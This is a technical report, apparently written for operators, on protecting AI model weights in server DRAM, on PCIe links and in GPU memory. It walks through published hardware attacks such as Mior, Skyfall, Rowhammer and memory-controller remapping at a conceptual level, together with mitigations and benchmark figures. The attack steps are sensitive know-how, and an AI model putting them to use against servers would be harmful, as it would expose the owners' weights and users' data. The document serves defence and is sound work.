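On AMD servers, the fix for BadRAM checks for memory aliases at boot and needs both a new BIOS and new SEV firmware. Once both are installed, bit 5 of the `PLATFORM_INFO` field in a guest's attestation report is set if the check has found no aliases since the last reset. For example, the bit is set in 0x25 but not in 0x05. The host can read the same result from bit 1 of byte 3 in the SEV platform status. These checks are part of the TEE firmware, so a server with only TME or TSME may not run them.

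An ordinary attestation report shows that a processor is genuine but not where it is, so an attacker could compromise a server in their own workshop and present it as one in a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* addresses this by having an organisation sign a certificate for the unique chip ID of each processor it manages. A customer checks the attestation report first, then compares its chip ID with the one in the certificate.

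The comparison works even if the attacker has stolen an attestation key, because the vendor's own certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. Checking the certificate added about 5 ms to attestation on TDX and SGX. If the organisation finds a server's seal broken, it can revoke the certificate immediately, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

*TEE Anchor* compares itself with three similar mechanisms:

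| Mechanism | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, using a separate security module called a TPM | Machines with a physical or virtual TPM |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA |

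Proof of Cloud, an industry project, also ties processors to verified data centres. These mechanisms all move trust from the chip to the organisation that guards it. *TEE Anchor* excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If a technician installed DDRop in a registered server, the forged report would pass, because the chip ID and signature would be genuine and only the launch measurement would be false.

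The original SGX uses write counters to ensure freshness, so it would detect a dropped write. *Rogue Memory* concludes that encryption with freshness almost entirely removes the risk from aliases. The researchers could still see when the encrypted contents of SGX memory changed, which reveals something about a program's activity but doesn't let an attacker restore old data.

An operator can't add protection against altered memory traffic to a server that lacks it. A buyer considering AMD's EPYC 9006 series, which has unspecified mitigations for physical attacks, can ask whether they detect replayed data and whether they cover ordinary memory under TSME or only confidential VMs.

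## Limiting what software and chip-level attackers can read on the host

An intruder with administrator rights on an AI server can read the model weights in plain text even when TME or SME is on, because the memory controller decrypts data for all software, including the kernel. Confidential VMs are meant to prevent the host from reading their memory, but researchers have broken AMD's version several times using only software.

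### A kernel read of a page of weights

Suppose the page cache holds one page of a weight file. Linux maps nearly all physical memory into the kernel's address space, so kernel code can read the page with an ordinary load instruction. The processor finds the physical address in the page tables and checks its caches. If the line is there, it's already in plaintext and needs no decryption. Otherwise the memory controller fetches the ciphertext, calculates the tweak from the address and returns the decrypted data.

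On a server using plain TME or SME, a request to the memory controller does not indicate whether it came from the kernel or the serving program. The processor checks permissions before sending the request, using page tables that the kernel writes.

An administrator rarely needs to search memory, because the root account can open the weight file or use Linux's debugging interfaces to read the serving program's memory. An administrator can also read crash dumps. When a kernel crashes, Linux can save the contents of memory to disk. It reads that memory through the controller, which decrypts it, so the dump contains plain text and remains readable after the memory encryption key is gone.

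An outsider can also gain this kind of access through a bug. In November 2026, KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* reported a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. On AMD hosts, the flaw lets a virtual machine that runs its own hypervisor reach the host's memory. With TSME on, the memory controller would decrypt that memory for the guest as usual.

### A device reads the same page

A GPU or network card can read an encrypted page by DMA. It sends a physical address over PCIe, the memory controller decrypts the line, and the device receives plaintext. With TME or TSME, this works for any address. With SME, the device has to set the C-bit in the address, but a malicious device can do that itself and needs no key.

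The IOMMU, which translates the addresses that devices use, can restrict which memory each device reads. The kernel sets up a table of the pages each device may access, and the IOMMU rejects requests for any others. If a network card has 64 MB of buffers on a server with 2 TB of DRAM, a compromised card could read 0.003% of memory instead of all of it. A GPU that loads weights from host memory still needs access to the buffers that hold them.

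This protection has gaps:

- In pass-through mode, a device can reach essentially all of memory.
- The kernel controls the tables, so the IOMMU offers no protection against an intruder who controls the kernel.
- The tables work in whole pages. If a driver shares a 1 KB buffer, the device may be able to read the other 3 KB of the page.
- To save time, Linux may wait briefly before it withdraws a device's access to a page. The page could hold other data by then.

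With TME-MK, the IOMMU's tables also hold the guest's KeyID, which lets devices read the guest's memory "in clear", as Intel puts it. The KeyID only enables decryption, so the list of permitted pages still protects memory from devices.

### Can an administrator read encrypted guests?

In AMD's white paper, Kaplan and colleagues describe a host that encrypts only its guests' memory. The hypervisor sets the C-bit in the page tables it keeps for the guests but not in its own. They conclude that a rogue administrator "would not be able to inspect guest VM data even with memory scanning utilities".

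This is true only if the administrator can't change the host's page tables. Suppose a guest's page is at physical address 0x123456000 and the C-bit is bit 47. The host can map the page in two ways:

| Address in the host's page table | C-bit | What the host reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0x000123456000 | 0 | Ciphertext |
| 0x800123456000 | 1 | Plain text |

Both addresses lead to the same DRAM cells, and SME has only one key. A scanning tool that uses the first mapping reads ciphertext, but a small kernel module can create the second mapping and read plaintext. The second mapping uses the same address as the guest's own, so the host can also read changes that are still in the caches.

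The hypervisor also needs a decrypted view of guest memory to emulate disks and network cards. On KVM, an ordinary host process usually does this emulation and maps all of the guest's memory. An administrator who can attach a debugger to that process can read the same decrypted memory without writing any kernel code. Encrypting only the guests therefore stops a simple scanning tool but not a determined administrator.

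TME-MK has the same limit, since the host can put a guest's KeyID in its own page tables. TDX prevents this. In Intel's example, a processor has 52-bit physical addresses and four KeyID bits, three of which belong to TDX. The processor treats bits 49 to 51 as reserved except in the special mode in which the TDX module runs, so the host can't form an address that uses a TDX key.

| Mode | What the host kernel needs to read a page in plain text |
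|---|---|
| TME or TSME | An ordinary mapping |
| SME | A mapping with the C-bit set |
| TME-MK | A mapping with the guest's KeyID |
| TDX or SEV-SNP | For a guest's private pages, a flaw in the protection |

### What confidential VMs add

A confidential VM has its own memory key, which the hypervisor can't use. AMD also protects the guest's data inside the chip, where it is unencrypted. Kaplan and colleagues explain that the processor tags a guest's code and data with a number that identifies the guest. The tag stays with the data in the caches and prevents other software from using that data.

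Separate keys don't stop a hypervisor from swapping a guest's pages around, so SEV-SNP adds the Reverse Map Table (RMP), the ownership table that BadRAM attacked. The RMP ensures that each physical page corresponds to exactly one page of a guest's memory, according to the Linux kernel guide. The design depends on the RMP being correct, and the table is stored in ordinary DRAM.

### Mior breaks SEV-SNP during start-up

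Mior, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, targets the RMP while the AMD Secure Processor is setting it up. The group describes the attack as software-only on its website, XCA. The page is dated 4 September 2026, but The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack became public in November.

Mior exploits the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. Its routing settings determine whether a request for a given address goes to DRAM or to a device. The attack works as follows:

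1. The attacker, who controls the BIOS, leaves these settings unlocked.
2. While the Secure Processor is filling in the RMP, the attacker redirects its writes to the memory of a graphics card.
3. The Secure Processor seems to read the values back to check them. The card returns the right values, so start-up finishes without an error.
4. Part of the real RMP in DRAM remains uninitialized, including the entry that should protect the table itself.
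5. The hypervisor can now edit the RMP.

With that control, the researchers switched on debugging for a confidential VM that didn't allow it. The Secure Processor's debug commands then let them read and change the VM's memory, and this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation reports described the harmless software.

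An AI server already contains the PCIe device that Mior needs. The attacker also needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which is hard for an outsider to get but not for a cloud provider. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted, so AMD promises protection against attacks like Mior, though not against the interposer attacks. Mior worked even with ciphertext hiding.

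The researchers tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 with Zen 5 cores. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not modify the BIOS on those systems. On a server with only SME or TSME, Mior gives the attacker nothing new, since the host can already read everything.

Mior was at least the third attack on the RMP's initialization in about a year. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes one that affects every generation of AMD processor with SEV-SNP. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde also redirected traffic on the Infinity Fabric, which let them read and write anywhere in a victim's memory. AMD fixed Fabricked, but the fix doesn't cover Mior, which is a separate flaw.

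A malicious hypervisor can record which parts of memory an Intel TDX guest uses while the guest runs a language model, and reconstruct a user's prompt from a single recording. The attack works without decrypting anything, and it leaks prompts rather than weights.

### Rearranging addresses in the memory controller

In August 2026, the security researcher Christopher Domas published Skitter Creek Bath Salts, an attack that gets past memory protection on older AMD processors. It uses registers that control how the memory controller maps physical addresses to positions in DRAM. These registers rearrange addresses, whereas the scramblers that cold-boot attackers defeat change the data.

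The processor checks whether software may use an address before the request reaches the controller. According to InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (2026), one of the settings that Domas changed is called `BankSwizzleMode`. A simplified example shows how such a setting can defeat the check. DRAM chips divide their cells into banks and rows. Suppose two address bits give the bank number, and the controller XORs them with two bits of the row number when swizzling is on:

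| Address | Row bits | Bank bits | Bank with swizzling on | Bank with swizzling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, protected | 11 | 11 | 00 | 11 |
| G, ordinary | 11 | 00 | 11 | 00 |

The processor stores secret data at P while swizzling is on, so the data goes to bank 00. The attacker then turns swizzling off and reads G, which now maps to bank 00 in the same row. The check tests only the address G, which is permitted, so it allows the request.

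Real mappings are more complicated, so Domas collected pairs of matching addresses and used a solver to calculate the rest. Changing the mapping also rearranges all the other data in memory, which would normally crash the machine. The attack avoids the crash by stopping the other cores, disabling interrupts and restoring the setting immediately after the read. Domas reached memory that belongs to AMD's security processor and to system management mode, which even the kernel can't normally read.

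The attack needs kernel access, as InfoQ's article later says, although its introduction refers to "unprivileged software". AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the attacker must already be an administrator. It lists processor families 15h and 16h as affected and offers no fix because their security support has ended.

Domas tested only family 16h chips, which don't have SME, so the research can't show how memory encryption affects the attack. Antipov (2026), in *Используете ПК на процессоре AMD?*, dates these chips to the first half of the 2010s, while HWCooling's *AMD Re-Enables RAM Encryption on Ryzen CPUs Following Criticism* says SME arrived in 2017 with the first EPYC processors. AMD stopped publishing details of these registers when it introduced the Zen design, and nobody has shown that the method works on EPYC. The attack doesn't involve Intel processors, so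 the research doesn't test TME either.

If a newer processor had the same flaw, encryption would probably turn the stolen data into noise, because the controller would have encrypted the line with the tweak for P but would decrypt it with the tweak for G. This assumes that the tweak comes from the address before the controller rearranges it. The attacker might still be able to save the noise and write it back later to restore old contents, as with BadRAM's aliases.

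For weights in ordinary memory, the answer hardly matters. An attacker who can change these registers can already read the weights through the kernel.

### Rowhammer bit flips

Rowhammer doesn't require administrator rights. A program accesses one row of DRAM so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program or the kernel. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes Phoenix, an attack Google developed with ETH Zurich. Phoenix got past the built-in defences of DDR5 memory and gave an ordinary program higher privileges on a desktop with an AMD Zen processor. Google is still investigating whether it works on other hardware.

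Encryption doesn't prevent the flips, but with AES-XTS each one turns a whole 16-byte block into noise.

This makes some attacks harder. A common target is a page-table entry, which tells the processor which physical page a program may use. One well-placed flip can redirect an entry to a page the attacker wants. If the entry turns into noise on a server with 4 TB of memory, three permission bits must happen to be 1 and the ten address bits above 4 TB must happen to be 0:

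```
1/2^3 × 1/2^10 = 1/8,192
```

Even then, the entry points to a random page. Most failed attempts would give the attacker nothing, and some would crash the program or the server.

Rowhammer attacks that don't need a precise change can still work. Suppose a one-byte flag is 0 when a user has no access, and the program treats any other value as permission. If a bit flip turns the flag's block into noise, the flag becomes nonzero 255 times out of 256. Google judges that memory encryption without cryptographic integrity "offers no valuable defense against Rowhammer". That seems right for TME and SME as a general defense, even though they make precise changes harder. Intel's optional integrity mode would detect most of these flips, but it isn't available for the basic TME key.

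Encryption can make the damage to model weights worse. A 16-byte block holds eight bfloat16 weights. If all eight turn into random bits, there is about a 99% chance that at least one is larger than 1,000. Trained weights are usually well below 1, and one such large value can ruin the model's output. An attacker therefore can't make a subtle change to the model this way but can more easily break it.

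Error-correcting codes repair many single-bit flips before decryption, so those flips don't affect the program. Google warns that these codes weren't designed as a security measure and can't reliably detect deliberate errors. PRAC, a longer-term solution, counts how often the system activates each memory row. It is an approved standard for future DDR5 and LPDDR6 memory, but current DDR5 systems don't support it.

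### Plain text in caches and registers

TME and SME encrypt data only when it leaves the processor, so weights, prompts and disk keys are unencrypted in the caches and registers. The processor's access checks protect them there, and a flaw in those checks can expose data even though it is encrypted in DRAM.

*SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, exploits such a flaw. The first-level cache can store a line in one of several places, called ways. To save time, an AMD processor predicts the way from a short hash of the address, then checks the full address afterwards. Different addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can choose one whose hash matches that of a secret line. The processor then briefly uses the secret data before the full check fails, and small timing differences reveal the data.

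*SKYFALL* extends an earlier group of these attacks, which AMD had already issued protections against. It finds that the hash also applies to physical addresses that only the processor or privileged software uses. It also finds a case that AMD's protections missed. A hypervisor can deliberately make a confidential VM fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the VM's saved state into the cache. The processor doesn't clean up that state, so the hypervisor can read what remains.

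According to The Hacker News, the team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. The test was easier than a real attack because the researchers had changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use an existing technique to run the VM step by step until the key appeared in the registers. A disk-encryption key, which is separate from the key that encrypts DRAM, could unlock stored model weights, so the attacker wouldn't have to copy them from memory.

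### Extracting the memory key

The memory encryption key is harder to reach than data in the caches, because software can't read it on either vendor's processors. An attacker would have to compromise the security hardware or read the chip's internal memory.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault-injection attack on the Secure Processor in the first three generations of Zen. The researchers briefly disturbed the processor's supply voltage while it started up, which made it accept firmware they had written. The firmware let them decrypt a confidential VM's memory and extract endorsement keys, which a chip uses to prove its identity during attestation. Endorsement keys don't encrypt memory, but an attacker who controls the Secure Processor has little need for the memory key, because the hardware can do the decryption.

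A thief who takes a running server with plain SME can't use the voltage attack to read what is already in its memory, because the attack has to happen during start-up and the Secure Processor creates a new SME key at each reset. The attack is more dangerous if someone tampers with the server and then returns it to service, since the altered firmware would be running before the weights are loaded.

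On-chip memory can also keep its contents if part of the chip still has power. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks (2022) used an external supply to keep one part of a chip powered while they switched the rest off and on. They recovered data from caches and registers without errors and without cooling the chip. They tested ARM processors of the kind found in small devices, so the result doesn't show that the method works on Xeon or EPYC.

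Neither paper reports recovering a TME or SME key, but that doesn't prove it can't be done. An operator should assume that a well-equipped laboratory with a running server has more options than a thief who has only stolen DIMMs.

### The order of work

**Limiting access to the kernel** comes first because an intruder there can read every ordinary page. Few people should have root access to a server that holds weights, and the serving software should run under its own account. Secure Boot and signed kernel modules make it harder to load code that changes page tables. Linux's lockdown feature, in "confidentiality" mode, blocks several ways for root to read kernel memory. Root can still open the weight file, so operators also have to restrict the root account. They should disable or encrypt crash dumps and install kernel updates promptly. For servers that can't be updated yet, KBY Technologies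 describes a module setting that blocks exploitation of the KVM flaw.

The operator should turn on the IOMMU in the firmware and check that Linux isn't using pass-through mode. The boot parameter `iommu.passthrough=0` tells Linux to translate the addresses devices use for memory access, and `iommu.strict=1` tells it to withdraw a device's access as soon as a buffer is unmapped. Both settings can slow transfers, so model load time is worth measuring before and after the change.

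These commands show the current state:

```
cat /sys/kernel/security/lockdown            # [confidentiality]
grep . /sys/kernel/iommu_groups/*/type       # DMA
cat /sys/module/kvm_amd/parameters/nested    # 0 or N
```

In the second result, "identity" means pass-through and "DMA-FQ" means Linux delays withdrawing access. The third command applies to AMD hosts and shows whether guests can run their own hypervisors.

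**Update the firmware.** Several of the known flaws need a BIOS update from the server's manufacturer:

| Flaw | What it exposes | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Confidential VMs on AMD | Platform firmware from November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Confidential VMs on AMD | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | Confidential VMs on AMD, and protected parts of the processor | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
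| CVE-2026-20712 | Data that Intel's UEFI firmware fails to clear, to a privileged user | BIOS update, announced in August 2026 |

The last entry comes from an advisory by Intel (2026), which lists several generations of Xeon. The advisory doesn't say that the flaw exposes memory encryption keys. After any of these updates, the operator should check again that encryption is still on.

**Confidential VMs are worth using where the host isn't trusted, despite their record of flaws.** They add little if the model's owner also runs the host and trusts its administrators. For a customer on someone else's server, they're the only option here designed to keep the host's software from reading the VM's memory.

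Such a customer should check the firmware version in the attestation report before releasing a key. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum SNP versions for Fabricked: 0x1C for EPYC 8004 and 9004 processors, 0x5 for the 9005 series, and 0x1D for the 7003 series, which also needs a separate mitigation bit. These minimums don't cover Mior, so the customer must also require the newer SEV firmware and wait for the platform update before trusting the host with valuable weights.

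## Protecting weights on PCIe and in GPU memory

TME and SME encrypt model weights in host DRAM, but not on the way to the GPU or in the GPU's memory. Before using the weights, a GPU server sends them over PCIe, the link between the processor and its expansion cards, to the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in the same package as the GPU. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing encrypts the PCIe transfers and, on Blackwell GPUs, the links between GPUs, but it apparently leaves the HBM unencrypted.

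### One shard on its way to the GPU

Suppose a server splits 1 TB of weights over eight GPUs, so each GPU gets a 125 GB shard. The shard starts on a solid-state disk that the operating system encrypts in software, so it's still ciphertext when it crosses PCIe to host DRAM. A self-encrypting drive would decrypt the data before sending it, so the link would carry plaintext. With software encryption, the processor decrypts the shard and writes it back to DRAM, and the memory controller encrypts it again with the TME or SME key.

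The GPU then fetches the shard by DMA. The memory controller decrypts the data first, as it does for any device, so the PCIe link carries plaintext. Intel designed TME this way so that existing devices work unchanged. Without this step, the GPU would receive ciphertext that it has no key to decrypt. Protecting the data on PCIe therefore requires a second layer of encryption, with a key that the GPU also holds.

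| Where the shard is | TME or SME alone | Confidential VM with GPU confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Software-encrypted disk | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Processor caches | Plain text | Plain text, which only the VM may use |
| Host DRAM | Ciphertext on the DIMMs | Ciphertext on the DIMMs, under the VM's own key |
| Transfer buffer, as the host's software sees it | Plain text | Ciphertext |
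| PCIe link to the GPU | Plain text | Ciphertext |
| HBM on a B200 or B300 | Plain text | Plain text, behind access controls |

Sending data unencrypted over PCIe is a realistic weakness. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, point out that PCIe analysers are common in the industry, where engineers use them to debug new chips. An analyser sits between the host and the device and records everything that passes. Someone who recorded the link while a server loaded its shard of the model would get the weights in order and without errors, a much better copy than a stolen DIMM would give.

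### Encrypted staging buffers

GPU confidential computing works only with a confidential VM. NVIDIA requires a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP. These features block devices from the VM's private memory, so the GPU can't fetch the shard directly. The driver instead uses a staging area, or "bounce buffer", in memory that the VM shares with the host:

1. The driver, running inside the VM, reads part of the shard from private memory and encrypts it on a processor core.
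2. It writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The GPU's DMA engine checks and decrypts it, then writes the plain text to a protected region of GPU memory.

The driver and the GPU's firmware agree on the key at start-up through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a link that others can watch. They encrypt messages using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys and a new counter value for each message, so the same data gives different ciphertext every time. The receiver detects any change by checking an authentication tag, and it rejects replayed messages because it keeps its own count.

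The PCIe transfers thus have the integrity and freshness that TME and SME lack. Freshness is easier to provide on a link because the sender and receiver need only one counter for each channel, whereas memory encryption would need one for every cache line.

The protection has gaps. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of the control messages between processor and GPU but not the metadata describing their queues, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of the design. That metadata could reveal something about the GPU's activity, though not the weights. NVIDIA's (2025) August release notes list key rotation as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs in single-GPU mode, so a long-running VM keeps the same transfer keys.

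### What the buffers cost

Three groups measured the cost on current hardware: Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*; Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*; and Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*. Transfers from host to GPU lose most of their speed:

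| Test | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang, B300, one CUDA context | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang, B300, best result with several processes | 55.6 GB/s | 34.2 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang, H200, one CUDA context | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, B300, pinned memory | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, B300, ordinary memory | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

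A CUDA context is the working state a program sets up on an NVIDIA GPU. Pinned memory is normally faster than ordinary memory for transfers, but it was slower with protection on.

The groups disagree about what limits the transfer speed. Asad and Grunseid found that each GPU's secure session runs on a single processor core, which can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s. Adding threads didn't help, and with 16 the speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Yin and Wang switched off the processor's widest encryption instructions and lost only 3.4%, so they attribute the limit to the small number of secure copy channels. Under either explanation, a server loads faster if it fills several GPUs at once. If storage can supply the data fast enough, eight GPUs would each receive a 125 GB shard in 12.5 seconds at 10 GB/s per GPU, compared with about 2.3 seconds at 55 GB/s.

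The loading software can affect load time more than the link does. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load the 59 GiB of weights in GPT-OSS-120B onto a protected B300. A loader that spread the transfer over eight contexts prepared in advance took 8.4 seconds.

Once the weights are in HBM, they stay there, so bulk transfers hardly affect inference. The remaining loss comes mostly from commands. Each time the processor tells the GPU to run a piece of code, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid counted about 185 such commands in each generation step of a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM:

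```
185 commands × 12 µs = 2.2 ms per step
```

This matches the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 ms, which cut throughput by a third. CUDA graphs record a sequence of commands and submit it as a single unit, which removes much of this delay if the graphs cover the whole step.

A second delay comes from reading back each new token. Without protection, the GPU copies the token to the host in the background while the processor prepares the next step, but with protection the processor has to wait for the copy. NVIDIA's changes to the serving program SGLang move this wait to a separate thread.

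The choice and tuning of software therefore explain most of the spread in the published losses:

| Workload | Throughput loss |
|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, MiniMax-M2.7 on four B200s, tuned SGLang | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, Qwen3-8B on one B200, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang, text generation on one B300, standard vLLM | 13–28% |
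| Verma and Drean, Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, vLLM | 30–48% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean, fine-tuning on eight H200s or B300s | 18–32% |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own results for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 hardware show losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. With tuned software, it is safer to plan capacity for an 8% loss than for 2%. The loss can be larger when answers are short, and in Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs it rose to 14.4% with 256-token outputs.

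### Link encryption and trusted device assignment

Newer hardware can remove the staging buffer. PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates packets on the link in hardware, so the processor doesn't have to encrypt the data in software first. A PCIe analyser records only ciphertext, and the receiver detects changes to the packets.

IDE protects data on the PCIe link but doesn't establish whether a VM should trust the attached device. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) provides a way to establish that trust. The VM checks the device's identity and configuration, the device locks that configuration, and the VM then accepts the device. After that, the processor lets the device read and write the VM's private memory directly. The industry calls the combination TEE-I/O.

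With TDISP and IDE, the shard would go from private memory to the GPU in one DMA transfer. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster because it avoids copying data through the staging buffer. All the measurements above used staging buffers, so they don't show the overhead of TDISP and IDE.

The main obstacle is that the processor, GPU, firmware and driver must all support TDISP and IDE, and any PCIe switch between the processor and GPU must pass IDE traffic through. NVIDIA's 2025 paper lists the method as an option for Blackwell but also describes it as a future alternative. In June 2026, Verma and Drean were still waiting for Linux kernel support. NVIDIA lists TEE-I/O as a feature of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. A buyer who wants TDISP should ask to see it working on the exact combination of processor, GPU and software, because the GPU's feature list doesn't show whether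 the other components support it.

### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

| Accelerator | Memory | Encryption of that memory |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | HBM in the GPU package | No |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 | HBM in the GPU package | No, according to companies that run confidential workloads on Blackwell |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | GDDR7 chips outside the package | Yes, in confidential mode |
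| NVIDIA Rubin | HBM4 in the GPU package | Not stated |
| AMD Instinct, including the latest parts | HBM in the GPU package | Not established |

NVIDIA leaves the H100's HBM unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package secure against common physical attack tools, such as interposers. HBM has no socket where an interposer could be inserted, and its wires run inside the GPU package. Consistent with this reasoning, NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its memory on the RTX PRO 6000, where the memory chips are outside the package. NVIDIA mentions no such encryption for the B200 in its release notes.

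The clearest statements on whether B200 and B300 encrypt their HBM come from outside NVIDIA. Yin and Wang describe the HBM as protected by access controls rather than encryption, and Verma and Drean state that it is unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid's introduction describes weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but the encrypted boundaries they list later don't include HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for "GPU memories" in passing. Their paper covers Hopper as well, so the phrase isn't evidence that Blackwell encrypts its HBM.

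Speed tests can't show whether a GPU encrypts its HBM. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 in confidential mode ran matrix multiplications at 99.8% of its normal speed, as one would expect if its HBM were unencrypted. But TME slows a processor by only a few percent, so a GPU might also encrypt its memory without losing much speed.

In confidential mode, the GPU's access controls stop the host's software from reading protected memory. The GPU blocks reads from the processor and other GPUs, and its DMA engines encrypt any data they send out of the protected region. On a server without confidential computing, an administrator can read the GPU's memory.

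NVIDIA's argument about physical attacks is plausible, but it has limits. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection they promise, so NVIDIA doesn't claim to stop a well-equipped laboratory from opening the package and probing the memory. The interposer attacks on DIMMs don't show that anyone has done this, and their boards wouldn't fit GPU memory.

HBM is a type of DRAM, so a cold-boot attack is possible in principle. The experiments by Halderman's and Yitbarek's teams used removable modules, which makes them poor evidence about HBM. A thief can't easily move an HBM stack to another machine, and memory next to a hot GPU should lose its data quickly. The more practical attack would be to restart the GPU in place and read what remains. On the H100, a change of confidential mode takes effect only after a reset that also scrubs the memory, which should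 prevent this attack. It is not known how much data HBM retains after a brief power cut without such a reset. An operator should therefore keep strangers away from a GPU for a few minutes after it loses power, as with a DIMM.

The documents are less clear for newer chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says its Rubin system "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", but that description would also fit access controls without encryption. NVIDIA's article on the Rubin architecture describes HBM4 in detail without mentioning encryption. Buyers of Rubin or AMD Instinct accelerators should ask for a written answer on whether the exact model encrypts data in HBM, and assume it doesn't until they have one.

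### Links between GPUs

GPUs that share a model also exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. During inference, this data is mostly intermediate results. Training methods that divide the weights among GPUs also send the weights over NVLink.

On Hopper, NVLink traffic is unencrypted even in confidential mode. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four NVLink switches to one VM, which keeps other customers off the links but doesn't hide the data from someone probing them. Yifan-Tan asked on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, whether a physical attacker could compromise this data, and the reply confirmed that one could. It added that analysers for NVIDIA's proprietary link are probably hard to get, that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that the probe might disturb the signal enough for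 the user to notice. These obstacles don't rule out an attack, and the price of PCIe and DDR5 equipment shows that such obstacles can shrink.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink in confidential mode, for up to eight GPUs in one VM. Asad and Grunseid measured 10% to 18% less bandwidth on four B200s, and the time for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Encryption probably isn't the main cause of the extra delay, because Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay per exchange on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink.

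On Blackwell, the NVLink switches are outside the trusted part of the system. They have no access to plaintext, so the GPUs now have to add up results that the switches used to add for them. Host software also programs the switches, and Yin and Wang point out that a customer can verify the VM and each GPU but not the routing tables. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the customer still depends on the host to connect the right GPUs.

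### Links between processors and shared-memory systems

Most GPU servers have two processors, and a shard in one processor's DRAM may have to cross the link between them to reach a GPU. TME doesn't encrypt traffic on this link, which Intel calls UPI, and SME and TSME don't encrypt it between EPYC processors. An operator should ask AMD whether the link has separate encryption on a given processor model and whether it is on by default.

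| Link | Product | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU, PCIe | Hopper and Blackwell | AES-GCM through staging buffers, in confidential mode only |
| GPU to GPU, NVLink | Hopper | None |
| GPU to GPU, NVLink | Blackwell B200 and B300 | NVLink encryption, in confidential mode only |
| Processor to processor, UPI | Intel Xeon | TDX and server SGX traffic only |
| Processor to processor | AMD EPYC | Not from SME or TSME |
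| Processor to GPU, NVLink-C2C | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, as part of confidential computing |

Some systems replace PCIe with a coherent link, which lets the processor and GPU use each other's memory directly while the hardware keeps their caches consistent. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, uses a link called NVLink-C2C that carries 1,800 GB/s. Each Vera processor has 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X memory, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. A GPU could read weights from this memory throughout inference, so encrypting it would matter long after the model had loaded.

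Vera is NVIDIA's Arm-compatible processor, so it has neither TME nor SME. StorageReview reports that confidential computing covers the whole rack, "with every bus encrypted in transit". It isn't clear whether "every bus" includes the wires to the LPDDR5X chips and the HBM4. StorageReview also calls this the first platform to cover a whole rack, so earlier Blackwell racks may not have the same protection.

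AMD's MI300A puts processor cores and a GPU in one package with shared HBM, so there is no external link between them to encrypt. The protection of that HBM is as uncertain as on AMD's other accelerators.

### Three servers

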